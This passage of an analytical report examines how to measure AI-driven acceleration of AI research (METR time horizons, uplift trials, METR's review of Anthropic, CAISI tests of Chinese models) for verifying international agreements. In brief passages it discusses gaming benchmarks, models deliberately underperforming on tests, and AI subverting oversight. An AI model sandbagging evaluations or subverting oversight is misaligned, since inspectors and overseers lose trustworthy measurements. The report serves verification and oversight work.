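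The interval is wide mainly because the suite has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks lay in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. A developer could gain those successes by training on similar problems in machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR later found that a few tasks can greatly affect a model's measured horizon. When it excluded the public tasks, which a developer could have trained on, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by about 40%, from almost 12 hours to a little over 7. Most of the difference came from a handful of RE-Bench optimization problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

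The shape of the curve also affects the result, and better performance can even shorten a model's measured horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. The steeper curve also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

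The human times are another source of error. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set are more likely to be overestimates, so the best models' horizons are probably too long. METR's rough correction would cut them by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out any cut from zero to 60%. Counting only people who succeeded biases horizons in the other direction. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that accounting for failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%.

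The growth rate is much more robust than the horizons, because an error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of 10% in the 3.6-month doubling time would put yearly growth between 8- and 13-fold. The trend might also be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

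The November suite has more long tasks, so METR can measure longer horizons, but most of its human times are estimates, which makes the horizons somewhat less certain. If the estimates for the longest tasks were all four times too high, a 40-hour horizon would really be 10 hours, which is about seven months earlier on the trend.

### Test tasks and real work

Critics also object that METR's tasks are too tidy. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions, whereas real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code and the cooperation of other people. Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This suggests that messiness affects the level of the time horizon more than its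 trend.

The choice of whom to time matters at least as much. When METR gave contractors issues from its own software to fix, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor 40 hours might therefore take an insider 2 to 8 hours. So METR compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or a freelancer, but in a leading laboratory, AI would replace the time of insiders.

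Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google to compare performance on real work with the METR trend. At 80% success, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

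These ratios probably exaggerate how wrong METR's measurements are. Naam estimated the METR horizons of the companies' models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. If the companies' figures use insiders' time, the difference between contractors and insiders could explain another large part. Neither explains why the gap has widened. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation, and according to Faisal the gap roughly tripled. A few months of data from two companies cannot settle how fast AI research is speeding up, but they are a good reason not to assume that it speeds up tenfold a year just because the horizon grows tenfold.

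### Cost and the meaning of equal steps

A horizon also doesn't account for how much a success costs. METR limits each run and checks that the model had a large enough budget, but it counts every success the same, however much was spent. If newer models succeed partly because they use more computation per task, part of the trend reflects higher spending.

That would matter a great deal under a compute cap. Suppose two parties have 10,000 chips each, and their models have the same 40-hour horizon. The first party's model uses 10 chip-hours per attempt and the second's uses 100. The first party could run 24,000 attempts a day and the second 2,400, so the first would have ten times as much AI labour. The expenditure horizon, METR's measure of the budget at which a person and an agent achieve equal gains, captures some of this difference. An inspector could also ask for the compute used per success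 alongside each time horizon.

A deeper objection is that equal steps on the chart may not mean equal gains in ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, claims that progress is exponential describe the measure and not necessarily the ability behind it.

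Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 models, and compared this with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty barely rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, so a model that moves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. This is fairly good news for METR, because the leading models' horizons passed 30 minutes long ago. But the data contain no tasks longer than 30 hours, so they cannot show whether the relationship stays linear as horizons pass a work week.

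### From a horizon to a research speed-up

The breakout formula uses how much faster a party's methods improve. Even an exact horizon does not give that number. To estimate it from a horizon, an analyst has to assume how research time divides between short and long tasks, how reliable a model must be before researchers hand over a task, and how much progress speeds up when labour is faster but experiments are scarce.

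Tadepalli takes task lengths from METR's suite and weights each task by its length, because one 40-hour task takes as much of a researcher's time as eighty half-hour tasks. But testers chose which tasks to build for the suite, so they may not resemble a laboratory's workload. A model with a 40-hour horizon would also appear to cover every task in a suite that stops at 30 hours. To allow for longer tasks, Tadepalli fits a Pareto curve to the tasks above four hours, which assumes that tasks become rarer only gradually as they get longer. For the strongest models, the result then depends mostly on the fitted part of the curve.

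Suppose, as an invented example, that tasks longer than *t* hours take up 1/√*t* of researchers' time. Half of their time then goes to tasks of more than 4 hours, and a tenth to tasks of more than 100 hours. If a model with a 40-hour horizon instantly does every task up to that length, people still do 16% of the work and research labour speeds up 6.3-fold. If researchers trust the model only up to its 80% horizon, which might be 4 hours, people still do half the work and research labour speeds up twofold.

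The table adds a second laboratory, where long tasks take up more of the time. The last column applies the results to the earlier example of a 100-fold gap, with equal weights for labour and experiment compute in the Cobb-Douglas formula.

| Share of time in tasks longer than *t* hours | Longest task the model takes over | Labour speed-up | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*t*^0.5 | 40 hours | 6.3 times | 12 months |
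| 1/*t*^0.5 | 4 hours | 2.0 times | 22 months |
| 1/*t*^0.25 | 40 hours | 2.5 times | 19 months |
| 1/*t*^0.25 | 4 hours | 1.4 times | 26 months |

All four breakout times assume the same AI model with the same horizon, and other assumptions would widen the range. If people had to check the AI's work, and checking took a tenth as long as doing the work themselves, the 6.3-fold speed-up would fall to 4.1-fold. The speed-up would be larger if people could split long projects into pieces the AI can handle, or switch to projects that suit it. Tadepalli's model allows for some of this with a parameter for how well AI labour can replace human labour across research tasks.

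Testers can avoid much of this chain of assumptions by measuring how much a model helps the people who use it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to speed up a script for further training a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups had an AI assistant, so this figure measures the gain from using a newer model instead of an older one, not the whole benefit of AI. It also comes from a single task whose result a program can measure, which is the kind that suits AI best.

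## Measuring how much AI speeds up research inside a developer

An inspector could observe from inside a developer whether its research is speeding up, instead of testing models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI accelerates AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Such evidence covers people and models working together, as they probably would in a breakout. But research can speed up for many reasons, so the inspector also has to work out how much of the speedup comes from AI.

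### Time saved, output and the pace of progress

An observer inside a developer could measure the time people save on particular tasks, the output of each researcher, or how fast the company's models improve. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast, and coding used to take half of researchers' time. Work that took 40 hours now takes 24, so each researcher produces 1.7 times as much. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights in the Cobb-Douglas formula, methods improve 1.3 times as fast. If methods used to account for half of the growth in effective compute, the company's models improve only 1.15 times as fast.

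Even time saved is hard to define, because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks quicker. METR distinguishes between the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do with it, and the change in the value of their work. In an invented example, a researcher's usual 40 hours of work takes 30 hours with AI. In the other 10 hours she builds charts and tools that would have taken 200 hours by hand, but are worth only half as much as her usual week's work. AI makes her 1.3 times as fast on her usual work. Her new 40-hour week would have taken 240 hours without AI, so she is six times as fast on the tasks she now does. The value of her work has risen 1.5-fold. She could honestly give any of these answers if she were asked in a survey how much AI speeds her up.

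### What trials and surveys have found

The most reliable way to measure time saved is a randomised trial. In July 2025, METR published a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. METR found that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, which overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

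The measured slowdown is out of date because the trial used tools from early 2025. METR tried to update it with a second trial, but announced in February 2026 that it was redesigning the experiment because wider use of AI had caused selection effects. Developers who rely on AI have reason to avoid a study that may forbid it, or to withhold the tasks where it helps most. If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves a quarter of the total time. But if the developer withholds those five tasks, the trial will show no saving.

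This problem would probably be worse inside an AI company, where few people would agree to work without AI. It is easier to randomise which model they get, as METR did when it compared people using Claude Fable 5 with people using Claude Opus 4.6.

Surveys avoid the selection problem but depend on people's judgment of their own work. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of this gain. If the workers overestimated it by as much as the developers in the trial did, the real range would be 0.9 to 1.3 times, which includes no gain. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to these workers.

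Staff at AI companies report larger gains. A thread by the LessWrong user wunan quotes a description of one system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2-fold and a mean above 3-fold. A mean that far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high numbers. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from early 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6-fold, up from 1.4-fold at the start of the year. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in October came from emoji votes in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

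METR had already criticised a more formal staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing may have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. In its argument, it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it, and this possibility matters most for breakout time.

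### Counting code and agents

Records of work don't rely on self-assessment. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under every standard economic model he tried, this increase implies that each researcher's effective output at least doubled, though others at METR disagree.

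If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each line of code still required as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work has become faster too, or that researchers can do more with code and less with everything else.

But Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold. The extra code may also be less useful. A commenter on Kwa's argument described testing many more product ideas with AI but finding good ones about as often as before. When code takes little effort to write, people try ideas they would once have rejected without writing anything.

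OpenAI has reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If agents got as much done in a workday as people do, OpenAI would have about four times the labour of its human staff alone, and its methods would improve about twice as fast under the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights. However, agents can spend days on duplicate attempts and abandoned code. A rising ratio shows that a developer is delegating more work, but inspectors would have to sample that work to find out how much of it contributes to better models.

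### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study so far of whether a developer's models are improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

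*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data METR saw. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Anthropic provided measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, benchmark scores of internal models, its own analyses of the AI speed-up, and forecasts of a future model's scores. METR also reviewed headcount, staff surveys and figures on AI use.

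METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Brinsa reports that the date each model became available to most employees was a particularly useful record, because it placed models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

### How much faster the models improve

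The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the company's scores rose before and after October 2025:

*acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before*

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic's models gained about as much in one year as they would have in two at the old rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread that replots METR's chart, gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which would make the old one about 15.

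The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also analysed the benchmarks in other reasonable ways, including with different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

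The interpretation of the scores depends heavily on whether internal models are included. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. An earlier Anthropic estimate, in the system card for a Haiku model, was about 1.7, and the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. With the internal models included, a jump alone no longer fits the scores, but dprkay finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep fits quite well.

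That distinction matters for breakout because a jump helps only once. The earlier example assumed a 100-fold gap and that methods and training compute had contributed equally to progress. In that example, an acceleration of 1.9 means that methods improve 2.8 times as fast and breakout takes 11 months. With a trend 1.63 times as steep, methods improve about 2.3 times as fast and breakout takes 14 months. If the other parties need 12 months to detect and respond, they are in time only if breakout takes 14 months.

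Drawing on more than the index, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. If AI caused all of the acceleration, those factors would correspond to breakout times of 19 and 6 months. The restriction to well-specified tasks is important because most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and models do worse on the open-ended parts of research.

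Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions but could not publish the redacted evidence. An agreement would have the same problem, because the data that best show how fast a developer is moving could also help its rivals catch up.

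### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but this is a subjective guess, and the main reasons for it are redacted. METR thinks other factors played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them, while another named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, according to Brinsa.

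The best rival explanation is nostalgebraist's, that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Anthropic's public scores did not speed up in 2024, when OpenAI's did. Each company's scores rose at a roughly steady rate, which suddenly doubled once and then stayed roughly steady. If reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's doubling and coding agents caused Anthropic's, we would expect the leading scores across the industry to be rising four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

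METR's account and this one partly agree, because reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration and AI assistance may have kept it going. They differ about the cause in October 2026. Several kinds of evidence could help to separate them:

- **Spending on reinforcement learning.** If Anthropic's scores rose in step with the computation it spent on reinforcement learning, and each unit bought about as much improvement as before, AI assistance is not needed to explain the rise.
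- **Pretraining efficiency.** Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining, so its late arrival cannot explain a faster improvement in pretraining methods.
- **The trend over the next year.** OpenAI's scores settled on a steeper but fairly straight line. If AI is driving progress and each model helps more than the last, Anthropic's line should keep getting steeper, unless ideas become harder to find at the same rate.
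- **An experiment.** Anthropic could give its newest model to some research teams and an older one to others, chosen at random, and compare how much their work improves later models.

METR saw the first two kinds of data and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its judgment therefore deserves more weight than a reading of public scores alone, but outsiders cannot tell how strongly the data supported it. gw raises a similar objection to METR's analysis of OpenAI's falling loss, saying it should have treated ordinary human research as the null hypothesis.

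Experiment compute is another possible cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The calculation uses a model in which software progress depends on labour and research compute:

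*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

When two inputs multiply each other's effect, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Suppose AI triples research labour, the company triples its research compute to match, and software progress triples as a result. Tripling labour alone would have raised progress 1.8-fold, and on that basis AI accounts for about 40% of the gain. But if we count compute first, tripling it alone gives a 1.6-fold rise, which leaves about two-thirds of the gain for AI.

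For an agreement, the 1.8 figure is more useful, because a party under a compute cap could not triple its research compute without taking chips from other uses. It is also uncertain whether Anthropic tripled its research compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that labour has accelerated but compute growth has not, and takes the result as evidence against the strictest theories of compute bottlenecks. If Tadepalli is right, that evidence is weaker. Records of how many chips Anthropic's experiments used each month would largely settle this disagreement.

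The table shows how AI's share affects the estimate for the 100-fold gap. It assumes that the overall acceleration is 1.9 and that a party under an agreement could not reproduce the other causes.

| AI's share of the acceleration | Speed-up in methods due to AI | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8 times | 11 months |
| 80% | 2.4 times | 13 months |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 16 months |
| 20% | 1.4 times | 23 months |
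| None | 1.0 times | 31 months |

A low share for AI is less reassuring than it appears from the bottom rows. Davidson points out that if AI did not cause the acceleration, something else made progress easier, and the same research effort now produces more capability than people thought. Under an agreement, a party that had not yet made full use of reinforcement learning could still gain from it after a breakout. Davidson also expects fully automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if the feedback loop never became strong enough to accelerate it further. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding as well.

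### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the work, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

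In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's main software. The private version of the risk report was less definite about the speedup, with a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the main indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

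METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met that threshold. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

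Nearly four months passed between July 15 and that statement. Some of the delay may reflect real uncertainty, because an estimate with a range as wide as METR's cannot reliably distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. Under an agreement based on a 12-month breakout time, the same delay would have used up nearly a third of that time.

A threshold of 2 could also come too late. In the 100-fold example, breakout time falls to 12 months once overall progress reaches about 1.8 times its old rate, if AI is the whole cause. Inspectors would do better to receive the estimate and its range at regular intervals than to wait for a developer to declare that it has passed a fixed threshold. The words "or expect" in Anthropic's policy help because they allow a warning before the acceleration shows up in finished models, but an outsider would find a forecast much harder to check than a score.

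### Indicators an inspector could check

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes measures that companies could track routinely, including the share of research spending that goes to capital such as chips rather than staff, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight. A rising capital share could mean that a developer is replacing human labour with AI, but it also rises when the developer simply buys more chips.

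The table combines these measures with others that Anthropic collected or gave to METR. It assumes that inspectors have access to the developer's offices and records.

| Indicator | Could an inspector check it? |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of internal models, with dates | Yes, by testing the saved models again |
| Chips used for experiments, training and AI agents | Largely, from data-center logs |
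| Pretraining loss | Yes, if the inspector supplies the test text |
| Capital share of research spending | Yes, from audited accounts |
| Code merged and agent-workdays | The count, but not its value without sampling the work |
| How researchers divide their time | Partly, from interviews and work records |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | No, except against a randomised trial |
| Incidents of AI subverting oversight | Only if the monitoring is independent |
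| Forecasts of future models' scores | Only later, against the finished models |

Dated benchmark scores and records of chip use are the most valuable combination. The scores show whether progress has sped up, and the chip records help show whether more computation caused it. METR had both but took them from Anthropic's own records. That may be good enough when a company has invited the study, but a party trying to hide a short breakout time would have reason to alter its records. Treaty inspectors would therefore want to rerun the benchmarks on stored copies of the models.

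They would also need a different rule for dating models. METR dates each model from the day most employees got access. A party could keep a new model within a small research team for six months, use it there to speed up the next one, and appear to progress more slowly than it did. Dating each model from the end of its main training run, which should be visible in the chip records, would make this harder.

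## Getting a measurement of another state's models

METR could study Anthropic from the inside because the company invited it. Under an agreement, the developer may be based in a rival state that would rather keep inspectors out, and the other parties are limited to the access they can get. They could test the models that the state's companies release, gather intelligence, run agreed tests on models the state declares, or place inspectors inside its developers.

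| Level of access | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published models | Scores on any test, without permission | Unreleased models and how researchers use them |
| Intelligence and public traces | That a large or unusually capable project exists | How much AI speeds up its research |
| Agreed tests on declared models | What a particular unreleased model can do | Models the state does not declare |
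| Inspectors inside developers | How fast research is moving and how much AI contributes | Other sites, and work left out of the records |

### US government tests of Chinese models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so one state can test another's without asking permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done this with several Chinese models. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November, it rated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading US models.

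CAISI estimated the lag when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on cloud chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check the setup. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks in cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table gives five of the nine benchmarks.

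| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing software issues | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond: science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024: competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |

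CAISI combined the results using a simpler method related to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each 400-point increase on its scale multiplies the odds of success by about ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

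Later models were closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June, matched the overall performance of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber operations, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months.

None of these evaluations tested AI research. Software engineering, the closest of the five areas, covers only the part of research that models already do best. An eight-month lag in general ability therefore does not show how much DeepSeek's models speed up DeepSeek's own work. But with the weights, CAISI could run the NanoGPT contest, or repeat METR's randomised trial with a Chinese model in one group. Its parent agency, NIST, is already seeking comments on draft guidance for evaluating uplift, which is how much AI helps its users.

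### Disputes over the size of the gap

DeepSeek's own report made V4 look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mostly because they used different tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its selection in advance and included private tests that no developer could have trained on. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but the model scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Private tests make CAISI's figures more credible to its own government, but they do less to convince China, which cannot check them.

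Other estimates range widely. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In November, Ahmed (2026) gave a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

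Some sources give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% by October. Such percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 matches GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but trails it by 39 points in hacking challenges. An average weighted towards tests on which every model gets nearly full marks will show a small gap even if the models differ greatly in research ability.

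Chinese commentators also question the motives behind American estimates. A report from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, put China 3 to 12 months behind. The editors' introduction to the Chinese translation, in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), calls the report a product of confrontational thinking that serves to lobby for suppressing China, and tells readers not to take it as objective fact. The introduction does not dispute particular scores, but CAISI's results would meet the same suspicion because CAISI belongs to the government of one likely party to an agreement. No existing forum solves this problem. The main network of government bodies that evaluate AI does not include China among its ten members, which are listed in NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

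### Intelligence and public traces

States can learn something about models they cannot download. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, powerful AI will probably be fairly visible once a state deploys it widely, because outsiders can use the products and observe the economic effects. Spies, leaks and whistleblowers can reveal secret projects.

But the same report names AI development and cyber operations as the two uses that outsiders may fail to detect. A laboratory that uses a strong model only for its own research sells nothing and leaves few traces. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, likewise concludes that states can observe a rival's broad activity, such as its investments in chips and power, but cannot reliably learn what its computers are doing.

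Intelligence would be most useful as a reason to investigate further. If a leak revealed that a laboratory had stopped hiring engineers because a new model does their work, inspectors couldn't use it to estimate how much the model speeds up research, but they would know which model to ask for. A state could also steal a rival's model and test it. This would produce a real measurement, but the theft would be a hostile act and would also give the state the model.

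### Declared models and resident inspectors

Agreed tests require the other state to participate, but not necessarily to be honest. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports the nearest existing example, a domestic one in which leading US companies have agreed to submit models to government testers before release. Between rival states, the testers would need proof that the model they receive is the one in use. Secure hardware can compute a hash of the model both during the test and in the laboratory. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single parameter, so if the two hashes match, the models are identical. To link the model to a declared training run, inspectors could repeat the last part of the run and compare the result with the model.

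A matching fingerprint does not rule out a stronger model elsewhere. Inspectors inside a developer have a better chance of finding one, because they can interview staff, read the chip logs and see which model the researchers actually use. They can also observe people and models working together, which no test of a model alone can measure. However, they can only inspect that developer, so in a state with several AI companies and a military programme, they could miss a stronger model held by another organisation.

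### Why a tested model may understate a state's capability

Outsiders often cannot test a developer's strongest model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back its weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A two-week delay matters little, but some developers keep models internal for months, and Anthropic has models it never released. At its recent pace of about 29 points a year on its capability index, a model four months ahead of the public one would score about 10 points higher. CAISI's estimate that Chinese models lag US ones by eight months compares only released models. The real lag would be 12 months if US companies hold models back four months longer than Chinese companies do, and four months if Chinese companies hold them back four months longer.

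Elicitation differs between parties too, since a developer knows its own model best. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and CAISI knew to use the prompt only because Z.ai had published it. For US models, CAISI obtained versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. It did not test any model with its built-in refusals removed, though a party that breaks out could remove them from its own models.

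A state can also use far more computation than a tester. CAISI capped its agents at 500,000 or a million weighted tokens on the benchmarks where they used tools. The caps make the comparison between models fair, but the results do not show what a model can do without them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its chance of success is 10% each time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88%. Repeated attempts help in AI research whenever a program can pick out the best result, though a model will fail at some tasks however often it tries.

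The same evaluation shows how access limits a test. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published the weights, and they ran only some cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. The model's overall cyber rating is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Laboratories also have private resources, such as records of thousands of failed experiments and scaffolds built around their own code. An outside tester with the same model lacks these, so it will measure a smaller research speed-up than the laboratory's own staff get.

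Pooling methods across companies could add more than any of these. Competing companies keep their best methods from each other, but a government that decided to break out could order them to share. Suppose each of three companies has a secret method that doubles training efficiency, and the methods work together. Each company's model reflects only one doubling. Pooling would give the best company two more, narrowing a 100-fold gap to 25-fold and cutting breakout time from 31 months to 22 at the sixfold yearly rate. If all three companies had discovered the same method, pooling would gain nothing. Tests of the three models could not show whether the methods were different or the same, but inspectors could find out by comparing them.

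Finally, a party may deliberately make a model underperform. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that for sufficiently advanced AI it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out everything the model can do.

### Open weights, copying and theft

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, every party with enough chips can run that model. The best open-weight model therefore sets a minimum level of capability and research automation for all of these parties, including states with no AI industry of their own. The minimum never falls, because nobody can recall the copies.

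Running a model takes few chips by the standards of a breakout. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill the memory of 35 H100s. That is just over twice the 16-chip limit above which MIRI's draft agreement would require owners to register a cluster. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could hold about 285 copies, each able to work on many tasks at once, but that would leave no chips for experiments.

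The minimum can rise quickly without a large training run. GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 by two months and uses the same base model, so inspectors who watched only for new pretraining runs would have missed the improvement. According to the developer's page, *GLM-5.3*, further training alone improved results on Z.ai's internal coding benchmark by 50% and more than doubled results on tests of exploiting software flaws.

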